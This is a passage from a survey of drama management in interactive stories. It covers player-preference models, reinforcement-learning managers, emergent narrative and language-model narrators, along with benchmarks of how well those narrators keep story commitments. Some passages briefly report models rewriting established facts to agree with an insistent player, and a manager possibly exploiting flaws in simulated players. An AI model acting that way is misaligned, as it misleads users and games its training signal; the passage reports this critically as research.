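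The ratings go into a table *R* with a row for each partial story and a column for each player. Most of the table is empty, because nobody reads everything. The better of the two methods they tried approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

*R* ≈ *W* × *H*

Each column of *W* lists the ratings that one type of player would give to every partial story, and each column of *H* describes how much one player resembles each type. The algorithm works out both from the ratings it has, so nobody has to define the types in advance. Suppose it finds two types. The first would rate story X at 5 and story Y at 1, and the second would rate X at 2 and Y at 4. If a new player's ratings fit a mixture of one quarter of the first type and three quarters of the second, the predicted ratings are 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.75 for X and 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25 for Y, so the manager takes the branch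 that leads to Y.

Yu and Riedl trained the system on data from 31 people who read stories from four *Choose Your Own Adventure* books, which together gave 154 complete stories. The most accurate version had six types of player, and its typical error was about one point on the five-point scale.

They then had 33 people read 20 short stories each, half chosen at random and half recommended. The random stories had an average rating of 2.94 and the recommended ones 3.89, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Among the 22 people who hadn't taken part in the training, the averages were 2.90 and 3.81. This is the clearest success for a player model in these studies, but the recommender was compared only with random selection, so it may have done well partly by avoiding stories that nobody liked. Comparing it with a system that recommended the most popular stories to everyone would have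 been a harder test, for the same reason that Thue compared PaSSAGE with a random manager that used the same mix of encounters.

Another experiment supported the decision to rate whole sequences. Yu and Riedl trained a model on 19 people's ratings of isolated plot points, then used it to choose stories for 14 others. The recommended stories scored 2.55 and the random ones 2.42, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

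### Guiding the player to the preferred branch

Yu and Riedl gave readers no choices in these experiments, to test the recommendations alone. They acknowledge that a manager that only picks the best-rated branch reduces the player's agency. They address this by writing several options for each branch and showing the player only some of them.

Suppose a player can go to a cave to look for gold or to rescue a friend, and to a village to rest or to buy a map. If the manager is steering the player toward the cave, and predicts that this player likes treasure and is bored by resting, it offers gold as the reason to visit the cave and rest as the reason to visit the village. Both branches remain open, but the player is much more likely to enter the cave. In a preliminary study, this significantly changed which stories players ended up with.

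Since the player can still refuse, the manager also has to consider what happens if its guidance fails. Suppose the player has a 30% chance of reaching a story with a predicted rating of 5 in one branch, and will otherwise end up with a story rated 2. The expected rating is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9. In another branch, the player has an 80% chance of reaching a story rated 4 and will otherwise get one rated 3, so the expected rating is 3.8. The manager should guide the player to the second branch, even though the best story is in the first.

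Yu and Riedl write that their manager can "manipulate players into making optimal narrative choices without reducing player agency". This is true if agency means having every branch available. But on Mateas's account, agency also depends on the reasons the plot gives players to act, and the manager picks those reasons to make one choice look better than the other. A player who would have gone to the village for the map never learns that they could have.

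### Learning what helps a student learn

In a teaching story, what a student enjoys may differ from what helps them. A student might happily wander around an island and rate the story a 5 without learning any biology. Researchers on educational games therefore train their managers with reinforcement learning, as Nelson and colleagues did, but to maximise a result measured in students instead of a designer's score.

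Jonathan Rowe, James Lester and their colleagues did this for *Crystal Island*, a game in which students learn microbiology by investigating an illness on a remote island. The game has a number of points where the story can go in different ways. For example, a character might explain a clue or leave the student to work it out. The state describes the student's progress so far, the actions are the different versions of the event, and the reward can come from a test of learning or a measure of engagement. A common measure of learning is normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

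gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5. The test comes only at the end, so the manager has to pass its result back to earlier decisions, as Nelson and colleagues' method did. One standard way to do this, Q-learning, keeps a separate estimate Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + η[*r* + γ · max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

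Here η and *s′* are as in that method, and *r* is the reward just received, which is zero until the test. The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The estimate for explaining a clue rises if doing so tends to lead to states from which students do well.

Rowe and colleagues trained managers from the logs of students who had already played. These logs record results only for actions the game took. If no character ever withheld the explanation from struggling students, the data can't show whether withholding it would have helped them. There are also far fewer students than possible situations.

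In *Interactive Narrative Personalization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang made up for the shortage of data by training neural networks to imitate players, then training the manager on these simulated players. Wang also replaced the table of Q values with neural networks called Q-networks, and reports that this approach produced effective personalised stories for *Crystal Island*. However, a manager trained on simulated players may learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation, so its success with them doesn't guarantee that real students will learn more.

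This method uses player data to learn which version of an event leads to higher test scores, but the teacher or designer, not the players, chose that goal.

### Do the player's ratings settle the matter?

A manager that follows a player's predicted preferences still decides for the player. In Yu and Riedl's experiment, average ratings rose by almost a full point even though readers had no choices, so high ratings don't show that players have influence over the story. A manager trained to raise ratings will preserve choice only if players rate stories higher when they have it. The experiment couldn't test this, because neither the random nor the recommended stories offered choices.

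Defenders can reply that the player's own ratings set the manager's goal. Someone who asks a friend to pick a film is still in control of the evening, especially if the friend remembers what they said about the last one. If players dislike being steered, their ratings should fall and the manager should learn to steer less.

The strength of this reply depends on the system. Yu and Riedl's recommender collects the player's ratings throughout and uses them to choose what comes next. C-DraGer collects ratings only after the game ends, so on a first visit the aim comes from other people and the designer. PaSSAGE infers tastes from the player's actions instead of asking for ratings during play. Thue argues that interrupting players with questions may spoil the experience the manager is trying to improve.

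Players' ratings also have to cover how the system steers them. C-DraGer stopped one of Sharma's players from reaching an ending that it predicted he would dislike. He noticed the block because he had reached that ending in his first game, and he felt manipulated. He said he would play such games again "if there are no deniers", meaning no blocks. Another player disliked the ending of his first game, and when C-DraGer blocked it in his second, he found the other ending more interesting. Sharma and colleagues propose asking players to rate the manager's actions as well as the plot points, which would let the system tell these two players apart. But players can't object to steering they haven't noticed, and one of theirs took the manager's hints for an ordinary part of the game until he played without them.

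One of the experienced players suggested a simpler solution, turning hints into actions that players could choose or ignore. Sharma and colleagues extended this to a companion character whom the player could decline to talk to. The manager would still predict what the player might enjoy, but the player would decide whether to hear about it.

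## Letting the player lead: emergent stories and language-model narrators

The fifth view does away with the planned plot, which the manager still follows even when it guides the player through a companion they can ignore. The designer creates characters and a situation, and the story is whatever follows from the player's actions and the characters' reactions. If the prince attacks Claudius in the first act, the system doesn't have to break his sword to save the king, or give the king's part to another character if he dies. The courtiers respond as frightened, loyal or ambitious people would, and the player has to deal with them.

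The main attraction of such a story is that it belongs to the player. In IN-TALE, the army training prototype, a captain who arrested the bomber in time still faced a riot because the story required one. Without that requirement, the arrest would have worked, and the quiet market would have been the captain's own achievement. Players could also trust the rules of the world, because nobody would have a reason to make a blow miss or move a key to protect the plot. The narrative paradox would disappear too, since it arises only when a designer has a planned story to preserve. The designer's intent would survive in what the characters want and what the world allows, much as the rules of football shape every match without deciding the result.

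In 2000, Aylett used football to explain this idea, called emergent narrative. Two teams with opposite aims, some limits on what players may do and a fixed time often produce something that people retell as a story. For example, a late substitute scores the winner, or a gifted but petulant player hits back after a foul and is sent off, and the team loses a crucial match as a result. Writers usually start from a plot, choose actions that carry it out, and settle the words and gestures last. Aylett proposed working upwards instead, so that words and gestures add up to actions, and actions to a plot. Actors do this when they improvise, for example, a scene in which a teenager has to tell her mother she is pregnant.

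On this account the player also does some of the storytelling. Each person makes a story from the events they saw, a process Aylett calls "storification". Supporters of opposing teams, for example, go home from the same match with different stories. Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* similarly shows some of the events of *Hamlet* as two minor characters live through them.

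### The story that may not emerge

The usual objection to emergent stories is that nothing guarantees a good one. Aylett concedes that a story may not emerge, just as plenty of football matches are boring. When British television gave live coverage of commandos ending an embassy siege, nothing visible happened for some time, then several baffling things happened very fast. Aylett found the version edited afterwards far more coherent. Emergent stories also run in continuous time, so they can't skip the dull parts as a novel does. Even a willing player may not know what kind of behaviour would help the story.

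Aylett's remedy is to trigger events that the characters can't control, such as a pink cloud that drifts into the Teletubbies' world and upsets the vacuum cleaner that swallows it. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide when the cloud arrives, and whoever does so is a manager causing a plot point.

No software could improvise well in 2010, so Riedl, in *A Comparison of Interactive Narrative System Approaches Using Human Improvisational Actors*, tested the objection by having professional actors improvise a murder mystery. The three playing suspects knew what their characters had done on the night of the murder. The detective, who stood in for the player, knew very little and had to name the killer. The actors performed six scenes without guidance. In three others, a director stopped the scene about every five minutes and whispered to one suspect a fact the detective needed, which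 the suspect then had to work into the performance.

The detectives solved three of the six undirected scenes and two of the three directed ones. Each undirected detective played twice, reaching no conclusion the first time and the right one the second. The directed detectives played only once. On first attempts, then, two of the three directed detectives succeeded and none of the undirected ones did. That supports the objection, but the numbers are tiny, and in two of the directed scenes the suspects had already performed the mystery twice.

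Riedl showed 11 people a film of one of two scenes, one directed and the other undirected. Their ratings of how believable and coherent the scene was did not differ significantly, although with so few viewers, only a very large difference would have been detectable. Riedl concluded that a manager helps when the designer needs something in particular to happen, and that the characters are essential to the quality of the result. Skilled improvisers can follow an instruction without it showing, and they may also steer a scene towards something interesting unprompted.

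### What language models changed

Before language models, designers wrote a fixed set of events and lines, and the program could respond only if it could match what the player typed to one of them. A language model can continue from almost any sentence, so a storyteller like AI Dungeon needs only a short description of the world and its characters. In *Player-Driven Emergence in LLM-Driven Game Narrative*, Peng, Quaye and colleagues gave 28 gamers a mystery with a fixed premise and let them talk freely to characters played by GPT-4.

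Such a narrator comes close to Aylett's improvising actors but lacks their sense of a scene. According to *Drama Llama* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), events happen without leading anywhere, and the narrator goes along with whatever the player suggests, however far it strays from what the designer wanted. *Elsewise* gives the example of an adventure about rescuing a kidnapped princess, in which the player finds and defeats the villain before the kidnapping, then wanders through a world whose story can no longer begin.

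The second fault hurts the player as well as the designer. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrator that has said the only key is inside a locked room. When the player replies, "I already took the key yesterday", many language models change the story's past to match. Accommodation, by contrast, leaves a dead guard dead and changes the plan. If players can open a lock by claiming to have the key, finding it is no achievement, and they lose the dependable world that Wardrip-Fruin and colleagues argue agency requires.

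The hard part is therefore now keeping the story consistent with the facts it has established and the events its designer wants, rather than understanding the player. Ma and colleagues suggest three reasons why language models find this hard. The model keeps no separate record of the world, so it has to infer the world's state from the transcript at every turn. Its training rewards likely text, and fluent text can still contradict the story. It also tends to give way to a player who insists.

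### Triggers in plain language

Drama Llama, which Sun and colleagues built, adds a very simple manager to a language-model narrator. It works in four steps:

1. The designer describes the setting and the characters, then writes a list of triggers. Each trigger has a condition in ordinary English and one or more stage directions.
2. The language model writes the next line of the script. If the line belongs to the player's character, the system throws it away and asks the player to type one.
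3. After each line, the system shows the model the script so far with the first trigger's condition, and asks for a yes or a no. It goes down the list until it gets a yes.
4. The system adds that trigger's next unused stage direction to the script, and the characters and the player react to it. Some triggers end the story.

In one example, the condition is that a woman named Sepideh has noticed Byron withdrawing from the conversation. The first time it is met, Sepideh raises her voice to ask if he is feeling okay. The second time, she angrily suggests that he go upstairs to rest, and the third time, she grabs his plate and takes it to the sink. The designer has written this escalation, and the model and the player supply the dialogue in between.

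These stage directions do the same job as the events that Weyhrauch's manager could cause, and they are much easier to write. But Drama Llama only replies to what has already happened, without estimating where the story is going or which reply would lead somewhere better. If the player never brings about a condition, its trigger never fires.

Six people with long experience of interactive storytelling tried the system and needed only three or four triggers per story. One reported that triggers did not fire as expected, and three found the results clichéd. When all six wrote about a friend who steps into a couple's quarrel, the premise of *Façade*, the friend tended to become more rational as the story went on. One of the six objected that people do not recover that quickly from a huge fight. The narrator's habit of agreeing may be the cause here too.

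*An Authoring Framework for LLM-Based Drama Managers* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes in Dramamancer, the same group's later system. First, when a condition holds, the system puts the designer's instruction into the model's prompt, where the player doesn't see it, instead of adding a stage direction to the story. It can also bring in characters, change the scene or move to the next act. Second, a fallback fires after a set number of turns in which no other trigger has fired, so a player who would rather chat can delay the plot, but not indefinitely. Dozens of authors have used Dramamancer, which shows that people can write with this kind of control, but not how players experience it.

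### Scripts, directors and actors

Other systems give the language model a script with objectives. Han, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *IBSEN*, divided the work between a director and several actors, all of them language-model agents. The designer supplies a list of plot objectives, and the agents repeat a cycle for each one:

1. The director writes an outline that leads from the story so far to the objective.
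2. It turns the outline into a short script that sets who speaks next and roughly what they say.
3. It gives the next actor the outline, a brief summary of the coming line and a few keywords.
4. The actor writes the line in character, drawing on its own memories and relationships.
5. The director checks whether the dialogue has reached the objective. If it has, the director starts on the next one, and if not, it cues the next speaker.

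The third step is a compromise between giving actors the full line, which they often repeated word for word, and giving them nothing, which could let them take the plot away from its objective. When a player speaks or acts, the director discards its outline and script and writes new ones for the same objective, unless the player has just achieved it. The player can therefore change how the story reaches each objective but can't change the list of objectives.

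Han and colleagues tried this on a story adapted from Henrik Ibsen's *Hedda Gabler*, in which the player can be a journalist at a press conference about a death. In 2024 GPT-3.5 produced ten complete plays with 14 objectives each in 785 turns of dialogue, or fewer than six per objective. The director started checking at the fifth turn, so most objectives caused little difficulty. After nine turns, the system marked an objective as complete even if no one had reached it.

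Other researchers also broke their stories into steps. *From Role-Play to Drama-Interaction* (2024) divided a script into small consecutive segments to help a language model manage the player's freedom and the plot together. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama*, use a similar "plot chain", a list of plot steps that the model marks as true once they have happened. IBSEN's objectives stay fixed, but this chain can change during play. Every five turns, the model first revises the chain and then acts on the result:

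*p*\* = Reflection(*x*, *p*, *m*, *o*, σ)

(*p′*, *y*) = Decision(*x*, *p*\*, *m*, *o*, σ)

Here *x* is what the player has just typed, *p* the current chain, *m* the characters' memories, *o* what they observe and σ the script. The outputs are the revised chain *p*\*, the updated chain *p′* and the character's response *y*. In a detective story, the player asks whether anyone in the room frightens a nervous woman named Masako, and the revised chain has her cryptically pass on the message of a hidden note. Wu and colleagues limited each revision to changing one unfinished step or adding one new step, because the model otherwise tended to introduce steps unrelated to the story.

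OPEN-THEATRE, a free toolkit released in September 2025, lets designers choose between such arrangements. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OPEN-THEATRE*, describe it, the designer writes each scene as a place and time, a motivation for every character and a series of plot steps, and the next scene begins when the steps are complete. Characters also need to remember what happened earlier. The system gives each stored memory a score and puts the highest-scoring ones in front of the model:

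score = penalty × (relevance + importance)

Relevance measures how well the memory matches the latest line, and importance grows each time the system retrieves the memory. The penalty multiplies the score of a memory from *d* scenes ago by 1/(1 + 0.25*d*), so a memory from two scenes ago keeps two thirds of its score. Within a scene the penalty is small, and a line from 20 turns ago keeps about 91% of its score.

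In 2025, Xu and colleagues compared three arrangements, all with memory. Simulated players with ten different personalities played three scripts, and GPT-4o scored the transcripts from 1 to 5.

| Arrangement | Consistent characters | Keeps to the plot | Seconds per turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent runs everything | 3.4 | 4.6 | 16.8 |
| A director and one actor per character | 4.6 | 4.0 | 40.6 |
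| A director and one actor for all characters | 4.3 | 4.3 | 25.0 |

Using separate actors made the characters more distinct but the plot looser, which is an old trade-off in storytelling. The differences are small, and a language model did all the judging.

A script can also be a graph of milestones instead of a list. The game master in *Narrative Adherence in LLM driven Games* consists of five language-model agents that follow such a graph, in which each milestone has its own conditions and prerequisite milestones. The graph resembles the ordering rules of *Anchorhead*, with a language model filling in the rest.

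### A record of facts under the language

Triggers and scripts tell the model what should happen, but they leave it to work out from the transcript what is true. Hybrid storytellers take that job away from it. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* stores the world as a list of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "wolf, is in, forest". Everything that happens is an operation with preconditions and effects, like a step in a story plan, and its effects add facts to the list or delete them. Suppose the player of a *Little Red Riding Hood* story types "tell Grandmother about the wolf". The simplest manager on the platform deals with this as follows:

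1. A language model looks for an existing action that matches the command and is possible now.
2. If there is none, the model writes a new action with its own preconditions and effects, and the system keeps it for the rest of the session.
3. The system compares the preconditions with the list of facts. If the player is at Grandmother's house, she now knows about the wolf. If the player is still in the forest, nothing changes.

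This manager also triggers an event at random moments or when the player does nothing. A second manager behaves the same way until the story reaches a dead end, where no action or event is possible. It then uses the model to generate possible next events, plays many random continuations from each, and carries out the sequence that most reliably leads to the designer's goal. A third manager lets every character act in turn after the player. In the researchers' comparison, none of the three did best on every measure.

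The check in step 3 stops a player from using a key that isn't on the list of facts. But the model writes the preconditions of new actions. If the player types "fly to Grandmother's house" and the model invents a flying action whose only precondition is being in the forest, the check will pass. The list keeps the story from contradicting itself, but the model or the designer still has to judge what belongs in the world.

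### Showing designers what a prompt allows

Unlike the writer of a branching story, a designer who writes a prompt doesn't know every path the story can take, and may find out what the prompt allows only when players complain. *Elsewise* presents a tool that tries to show designers these paths before release. A language model plays the story many times in the roles of different kinds of player. The designer picks a question about each moment, such as how brave the hero is being, and the model labels every moment with an answer. The tool then groups moments that have the same label at the same point in their sessions into a cluster of dots and draws lines between clusters, so that dozens of free-form sessions look like an ordinary branching diagram.

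The paper follows an imaginary writer, Alice, whose children's story should teach that a small act of courage can change everything. The player is a duckling in a pond that a bullying goose controls. Alice adds a rule that the other ducks will join in if the duckling stands up to the goose. The diagram shows that this hardly ever happens, because the duckling's mother keeps discouraging it, so Alice rewrites the mother. It also shows ducklings who end up happy without any courage by leaving and finding a better pond. Alice adds a rule that a duckling who tries to leave will realise it has to stay.

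The tool has done its job for the designer, but leaving for a better pond is the kind of event Aylett values. The player thought of it, the world allowed it, and it makes a decent story. The new rule also determines what the player's own character, the duckling, believes. Because the tool makes unplanned stories easy to see, it also makes them easy to remove, and whether to keep them is a matter of the designer's taste.

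Twelve people, most of whom had made interactive stories with AI before, wrote one story with the tool and one without it, testing the second themselves. On a seven-point scale, their median confidence in anticipating what players would experience was 6 with the tool and 3.5 without it. They also felt more in control with the tool (6 against 4), though that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The tool showed them only simulated players, in sessions of at most five rounds. They rated the agency their stories gave players at 4, the midpoint of the scale, with either method, even though players could type anything. One participant pointed out that a player can go on forever without advancing the plot.

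### Can a narrator keep its commitments?

Ma and colleagues put numbers on the problem in a benchmark called NCP-Bench, with results dated August 2026. They turned the synopses of 100 films into interactive stories and gave the player one character in each. Every story comes with three things:

- A list of facts that are true at the start.
- The film's main plot steps in order.
- A set of commitments. Some are conditions that must hold for part of the story (the player stays undercover until someone exposes them), some fix an order (the betrayal comes after the alliance), and some are achievements (the player obtains the evidence).

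A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the character and causes trouble in plausible ways, such as accusing people without evidence or trying to skip ahead. In *Iron Man*, for example, a player might use advanced gadgets to avoid the hero's capture. The model under test narrates. After each reply, an auditor, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, looks for contradictions of established facts, broken commitments, and replies that ignore what the player did. The narrator may block or redirect an action, as in any mediation, but it has to acknowledge the action and explain the outcome. The auditor checks each suspected conflict a second time, and the session ends if the conflict is confirmed. Otherwise, the session continues until the narrator has met every achievement or 100 turns have passed.

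The table gives the results for the six models, each over 100 stories. The last three columns show the percentage of sessions that ended in each kind of conflict. One reply can contain more than one kind.

| Model | Average turns | Plot steps covered | Commitments met | Fact contradicted | Commitment broken | Player ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.92 | 9.94% | 11.22% | 40% | 24% | 31% |
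| GPT-4o-mini | 24.80 | 10.57% | 10.90% | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.76 | 13.16% | 10.60% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.88 | 15.40% | 13.42% | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.87 | 12.07% | 10.37% | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.88 | 10.26% | 5.18% | 66% | 54% | 11% |

After 20 turns, 42% of the sessions with GPT-5.2, the best model, were still free of conflict, which implies a risk of about 4% per turn. Only 3.5% of all 600 sessions reached 100 turns, and most of those still had unmet commitments. Slow progress explains part of the shortfall. GPT-5.2 covered about 0.3% of the plot per turn, so even without mistakes it would have told less than a third of the film in 100 turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved about three times as fast and broke down in half the time.

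Someone who wants the player to lead can discount some of the failures in this table. If the player finds a clever way to avoid Iron Man's capture, breaking the commitment to the film's plot may be a good outcome. Contradicted facts are harder to dismiss because they were the most common failure for every model and spoil the player's story as much as the designer's. In one session, the narrator erased a suspect from a scene after the player had identified them.

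Ma and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player, using GPT-5.4-mini as the auditor. Sessions averaged 46 turns instead of 22, and 19 of the 100 reached the limit instead of three. Broken commitments fell from 26% to 9%, but contradicted facts fell only from 60% to 56%. Most of the failures therefore occur without players trying to cause them.

In another test, a memory system made the narrator better at keeping to the designer's story but less attentive to the player. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a system called HiAgent, which summarises what has happened so far. Broken commitments fell from 26% of sessions to 4%, while replies that ignored the player rose from 13% to 38%. Longer sessions explain little of that rise, since the rate per turn also roughly doubled. Ma and colleagues think the summaries kept the plot but lost the details of what the player had done.

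The auditors seem reliable enough for these comparisons. Human experts reviewed 100 verdicts on GPT-4o-mini and disputed four, and three different auditing models found contradicted facts in 60%, 64% and 67% of its sessions. But the rule that one conflict ends a session is harsh. One narrator placed a character in a doorway when the character had last been on a bridge, and a real player might not have noticed or cared. So the 42% doesn't mean that people would have given up on the other 58% of sessions.

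These models are also no longer the strongest. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are tested on ARC-AGI-3, where they must work out the rules of unfamiliar games just by playing them. Fable 5.2 also wrote the first version of a browser shooting game from one prompt in about eight hours. Models that can stay on track for that long may well hold a story together for longer, but NCP-Bench has no scores for them. Luo and colleagues find that shared tests of AI in games measure play with clear rules much better than they measure sustained adaptation or what people experience.

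### What happens when people play

Researchers have tested most of these systems with designers and simulated players but with few real players. The best study from 2025 is by Wu and colleagues, who presented it at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They adapted a *Detective Conan* mystery in which a typhoon traps a group of people in a station, and used GPT-4o to run the characters. Ten volunteers played it, each keeping to a personality agreed beforehand, and so did ten GPT-4o agents with awkward personalities, such as a grumpy man and a fan who kept changing the subject. All 20 played three versions, and six annotators with a background in the humanities rated the 60 transcripts from 1 to 5.

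| Version | Story complete | Pace of the plot | Player's influence | Meets player's intentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director with separate actors | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| One agent for the opening scene, director and actors after it | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The same, without revising the plot chain | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Revising the plot chain raised the ratings for both player influence and pace, so a storyteller that adjusts its own script does not have to weaken the plot to give players more influence. Of the first two versions, the one that used separate actors throughout gave players slightly more influence but a clearly slower story, because information got lost between the director and the actors.

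The ratings came from people who read the transcripts, not from the players. A reader can see that Masako answered the question about who frightened her, but not whether the player who asked felt that it mattered. The human players' transcripts scored 3.9 for influence, and the awkward agents' transcripts scored 4.1. Wu and colleagues suspect that the agents were more eager to interact and drew out livelier replies, which suggests that the measure favors active players. The agents also missed more of the plot and scored 4.1 for pace, compared with 4.5 for the human players.

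Two failures show where a player's freedom still conflicts with a script. When a player told Masako that she didn't look well and offered to help, the revised plot had her hand over a note with a warning that belonged to the next scene. The agent that rewrote the plot had access to the whole script, and it revealed the secret early in response to the player's offer. Another player asked whether anyone liked tennis, and the storyteller added a tennis court to the station. Wu and colleagues count this as an error because the script has no tennis court and a player might set off to find it. A narrator with no script would have described the court and let the player use it.

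## How these systems were tested and what the tests can show

Wu and colleagues had people read transcripts and rate how much influence the players had. Weyhrauch used a formula to score sessions with no human player, and Thue asked students how much fun they had just had. Each result is an average score for a system, but the scores measure different things, so a storyteller that does well on one may do badly on another.

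| Method | What researchers do | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designer's formula with simulated players | A program plays many sessions and the formula scores them | The manager achieves the designer's aim when players behave as predicted | Whether the aim suits people, and whether people behave that way |
| Structure of the story space | Count the stories players can reach or the choices open to them, or estimate the work of writing an equivalent script | Players could have changed the story, or the method saves the designer work | Whether players notice or care about the differences |
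| Players' questionnaires | Ask people about fun and influence after they play | People preferred this version to the one it was compared with | Which part of the system they liked, and whether the influence they felt was real |
| Players' behaviour | Study logs and video of play | Players used the freedom they had | What they wanted and whether they enjoyed it |
| Language models as players or judges | One model plays many characters, or rates transcripts | The storyteller copes with many styles of play, or avoids obvious faults such as contradictions | Whether people would play that way, and which faults would bother them |

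### When the formula sets the aim and marks the result

In a simulated test, the designer writes a scoring formula, the manager picks the actions that raise the score, and the researchers report how far it rose. The test can expose a fault in the manager's search, as it did when Weyhrauch's sampling search failed on *Anchorhead*, but it can't expose a fault in the formula. If a designer gives too much weight to keeping events in one place, the manager will keep players in one place and the score will go up.

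Comparing the formula's scores with an outside judgment would help. According to Chen and colleagues, Weyhrauch showed that a formula's scores can match experts' ratings of the experience. That is evidence for his formula, but experts may value different things than players do.

The simulated player is part of the same problem because it usually follows the manager's own player model, so the test covers only behavior that the model predicts.

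A player who acts at random also has no wishes to frustrate. If the manager blocks the crypt in *Anchorhead*, the simulated player draws another plot point, and the score falls only by the penalty the designer set for blocking. A person might have spent twenty minutes looking for the key to that crypt. The choices feature doesn't measure that loss either, since it only counts the events that could come next.

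### Why a poor rating may not be the manager's fault

Real players have wishes, but it is hard to tell how much of their rating is due to the manager. Roberts and Isbell point out that if players rate a story no higher with a manager, the story may already be so good, or so bad, that steering can't change much. The designer may also have lacked the right tools, and players who dislike being forced may rate a method poorly when it would have worked well with one more hint.

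Players' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Dow and colleagues collected three months of logs and video in the gallery where visitors played *Façade*, and interviews with players helped them work out what people were trying to do. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the kinds of actions players took had almost no correlation with their ratings, so a log full of actions is weak evidence that someone enjoyed the story.

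In 2008, Roberts and Isbell avoided the problem of ratings by assuming that the writing was good and proposing ten criteria for judging what each method makes possible. The last two columns of the table give their marks for a manager that searches during play and for one that learns its policy in advance. "Yes" means the method is well designed for the criterion, "no" means its designers did not build for it, and "depends" means the answer varies with how a game implements the method.

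| Criterion | What a manager should do | Search | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Decide without a delay that players notice | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Have the characters work together to improve the player's experience | Depends | Depends |
| Replayability | Keep repeat sessions both varied and good | No | No |
| Authorial control | Let the designer influence what players experience | Depends | Depends |
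| Player autonomy | Leave players free to pursue their own goals | Depends | Depends |
| Ease of authoring | Avoid adding to the work of writing a good story | No | No |
| Adaptability | Make use of the individual player's characteristics | No | No |
| Soundness | Allow verifiable claims about the system as a whole | No | Yes |
| Invisibility | Avoid seeming overly manipulative | Depends | Depends |
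| Measurability | Make it possible to measure the satisfaction of designers and players | Yes | Yes |

Roberts and Isbell, who had helped build the learned version, say that some criteria conflict and that none matters more than the others in general. Both methods get a rating of "depends" for authorial control, player autonomy and invisibility, so the criteria don't settle how well either one balances the designer against the player, and finding out requires testing a particular game.

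Roberts and Isbell's "yes" for measurability is generous. They give it because the evaluation function provides a solid basis for measuring performance, but they also say the function doesn't reflect what players prefer. It therefore meets only the part of their criterion that concerns the designer.

### *EMPath*: one manager, simulated and real players

*Integrating Drama Management into an Adventure Game* (Sullivan, Chen and Mateas, 2008) described the first playable game to use the search-based method in its later form. In *EMPath*, which resembles the *Zelda* adventure games, the player has to escape from a dungeon of 25 rooms. The stairs are dark and blocked by rubble. A monkey king has a candle, a prisoner has a talisman that clears the rubble, and a guard has the key to the prisoner's cell. The drama manager can remove a note that tells the player where to find something, leave a note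 in the next room, or make the next enemy the player kills drop one. The game has at most ten plot points and 32 manager actions, few enough for the manager to search to the end of the story.

To adapt the method to a real map, Sullivan and colleagues added a feature called story density, which lowers the score if the player wanders too long between plot points or meets them too close together. They measured the spacing in moves between rooms. The manager predicts the number of moves by adding the rows and columns between two plot points and multiplying the total by 1.5, because players rarely take the shortest route. If the candle is two columns and three rows away, it predicts 7.5 moves.

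The manager raised the designer's score in tests with simulated players. The 2008 paper mentions preliminary signs of a positive effect with human players, and Sullivan later described studies with 50 people, 20 of them in pilot tests, as "very promising". But after more than 100 people had played, Chen wrote in *Inventing the Future of AI for Games* that games built for research are often too small to show significant results.

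In *Authorial Leverage*, Chen (2021) describes a test of the manager with 100 people. One group played with the manager, and the other with a manager that never acted. Players did not know which group they were in. The results were inconclusive, and Chen gives no scores for the groups.

Chen blames a mismatch between the game and the questions. In one question, the researchers asked whether players could see a chain of cause and effect, because they wanted to know if players noticed the qualities the formula rewarded. But the formula covered only plot points, and players couldn't tell those from other events in the game, such as dying or killing minor enemies.

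The test was also small. If the groups were equal in size, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when that difference was about 0.56 standard deviations or more. That is just over half a point on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point. The developers had also designed *EMPath* to be playable without a manager, so a manager had less to improve.

The manager scored well on its designers' formula, but a reasonably careful test with people playing the same game couldn't show whether it helped them. This is a good reason not to treat simulated scores as evidence of enjoyment, though it doesn't prove the manager was useless.

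### How hard would an equivalent script be to write?

After the player test, the group assessed what the manager offers designers. Chen and colleagues define authorial leverage as the power a tool gives a designer to create a good interactive experience, relative to how complicated the tool is to use. They compared the manager with the triggers designers normally write, such as "if the player has the key and has not met the prisoner, drop a note", by working out which triggers would reproduce its behaviour.

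They ran the manager on *EMPath* with a simulated player for 2,500 stories, which gave 22,000 examples of a partly complete story and the action the manager took next. Each example recorded which plot points and manager actions had occurred and the order of the plot points. A standard learning algorithm turned the examples into a decision tree, in which each branching point is a yes-or-no question about the story so far and each endpoint is an action. Each path from the top of the tree to an endpoint is one trigger.

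The researchers tested trees of different sizes. A tree of 17 nodes was barely better than no manager. The tree that matched the manager most closely had 70 nodes, and much larger trees did worse because they had memorised the examples. Chen and colleagues concluded that writing the equivalent rules by hand would be infeasible even for this small game. That seems too strong, because a yes-or-no tree of 70 nodes has only about 35 endpoints, and a patient designer could write 35 rules. The rules would need care, though, since the learned trees sometimes called for events that had already happened or left an essential event blocked.

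The growth of the tree is better evidence. Chen and colleagues built two larger versions of the game:

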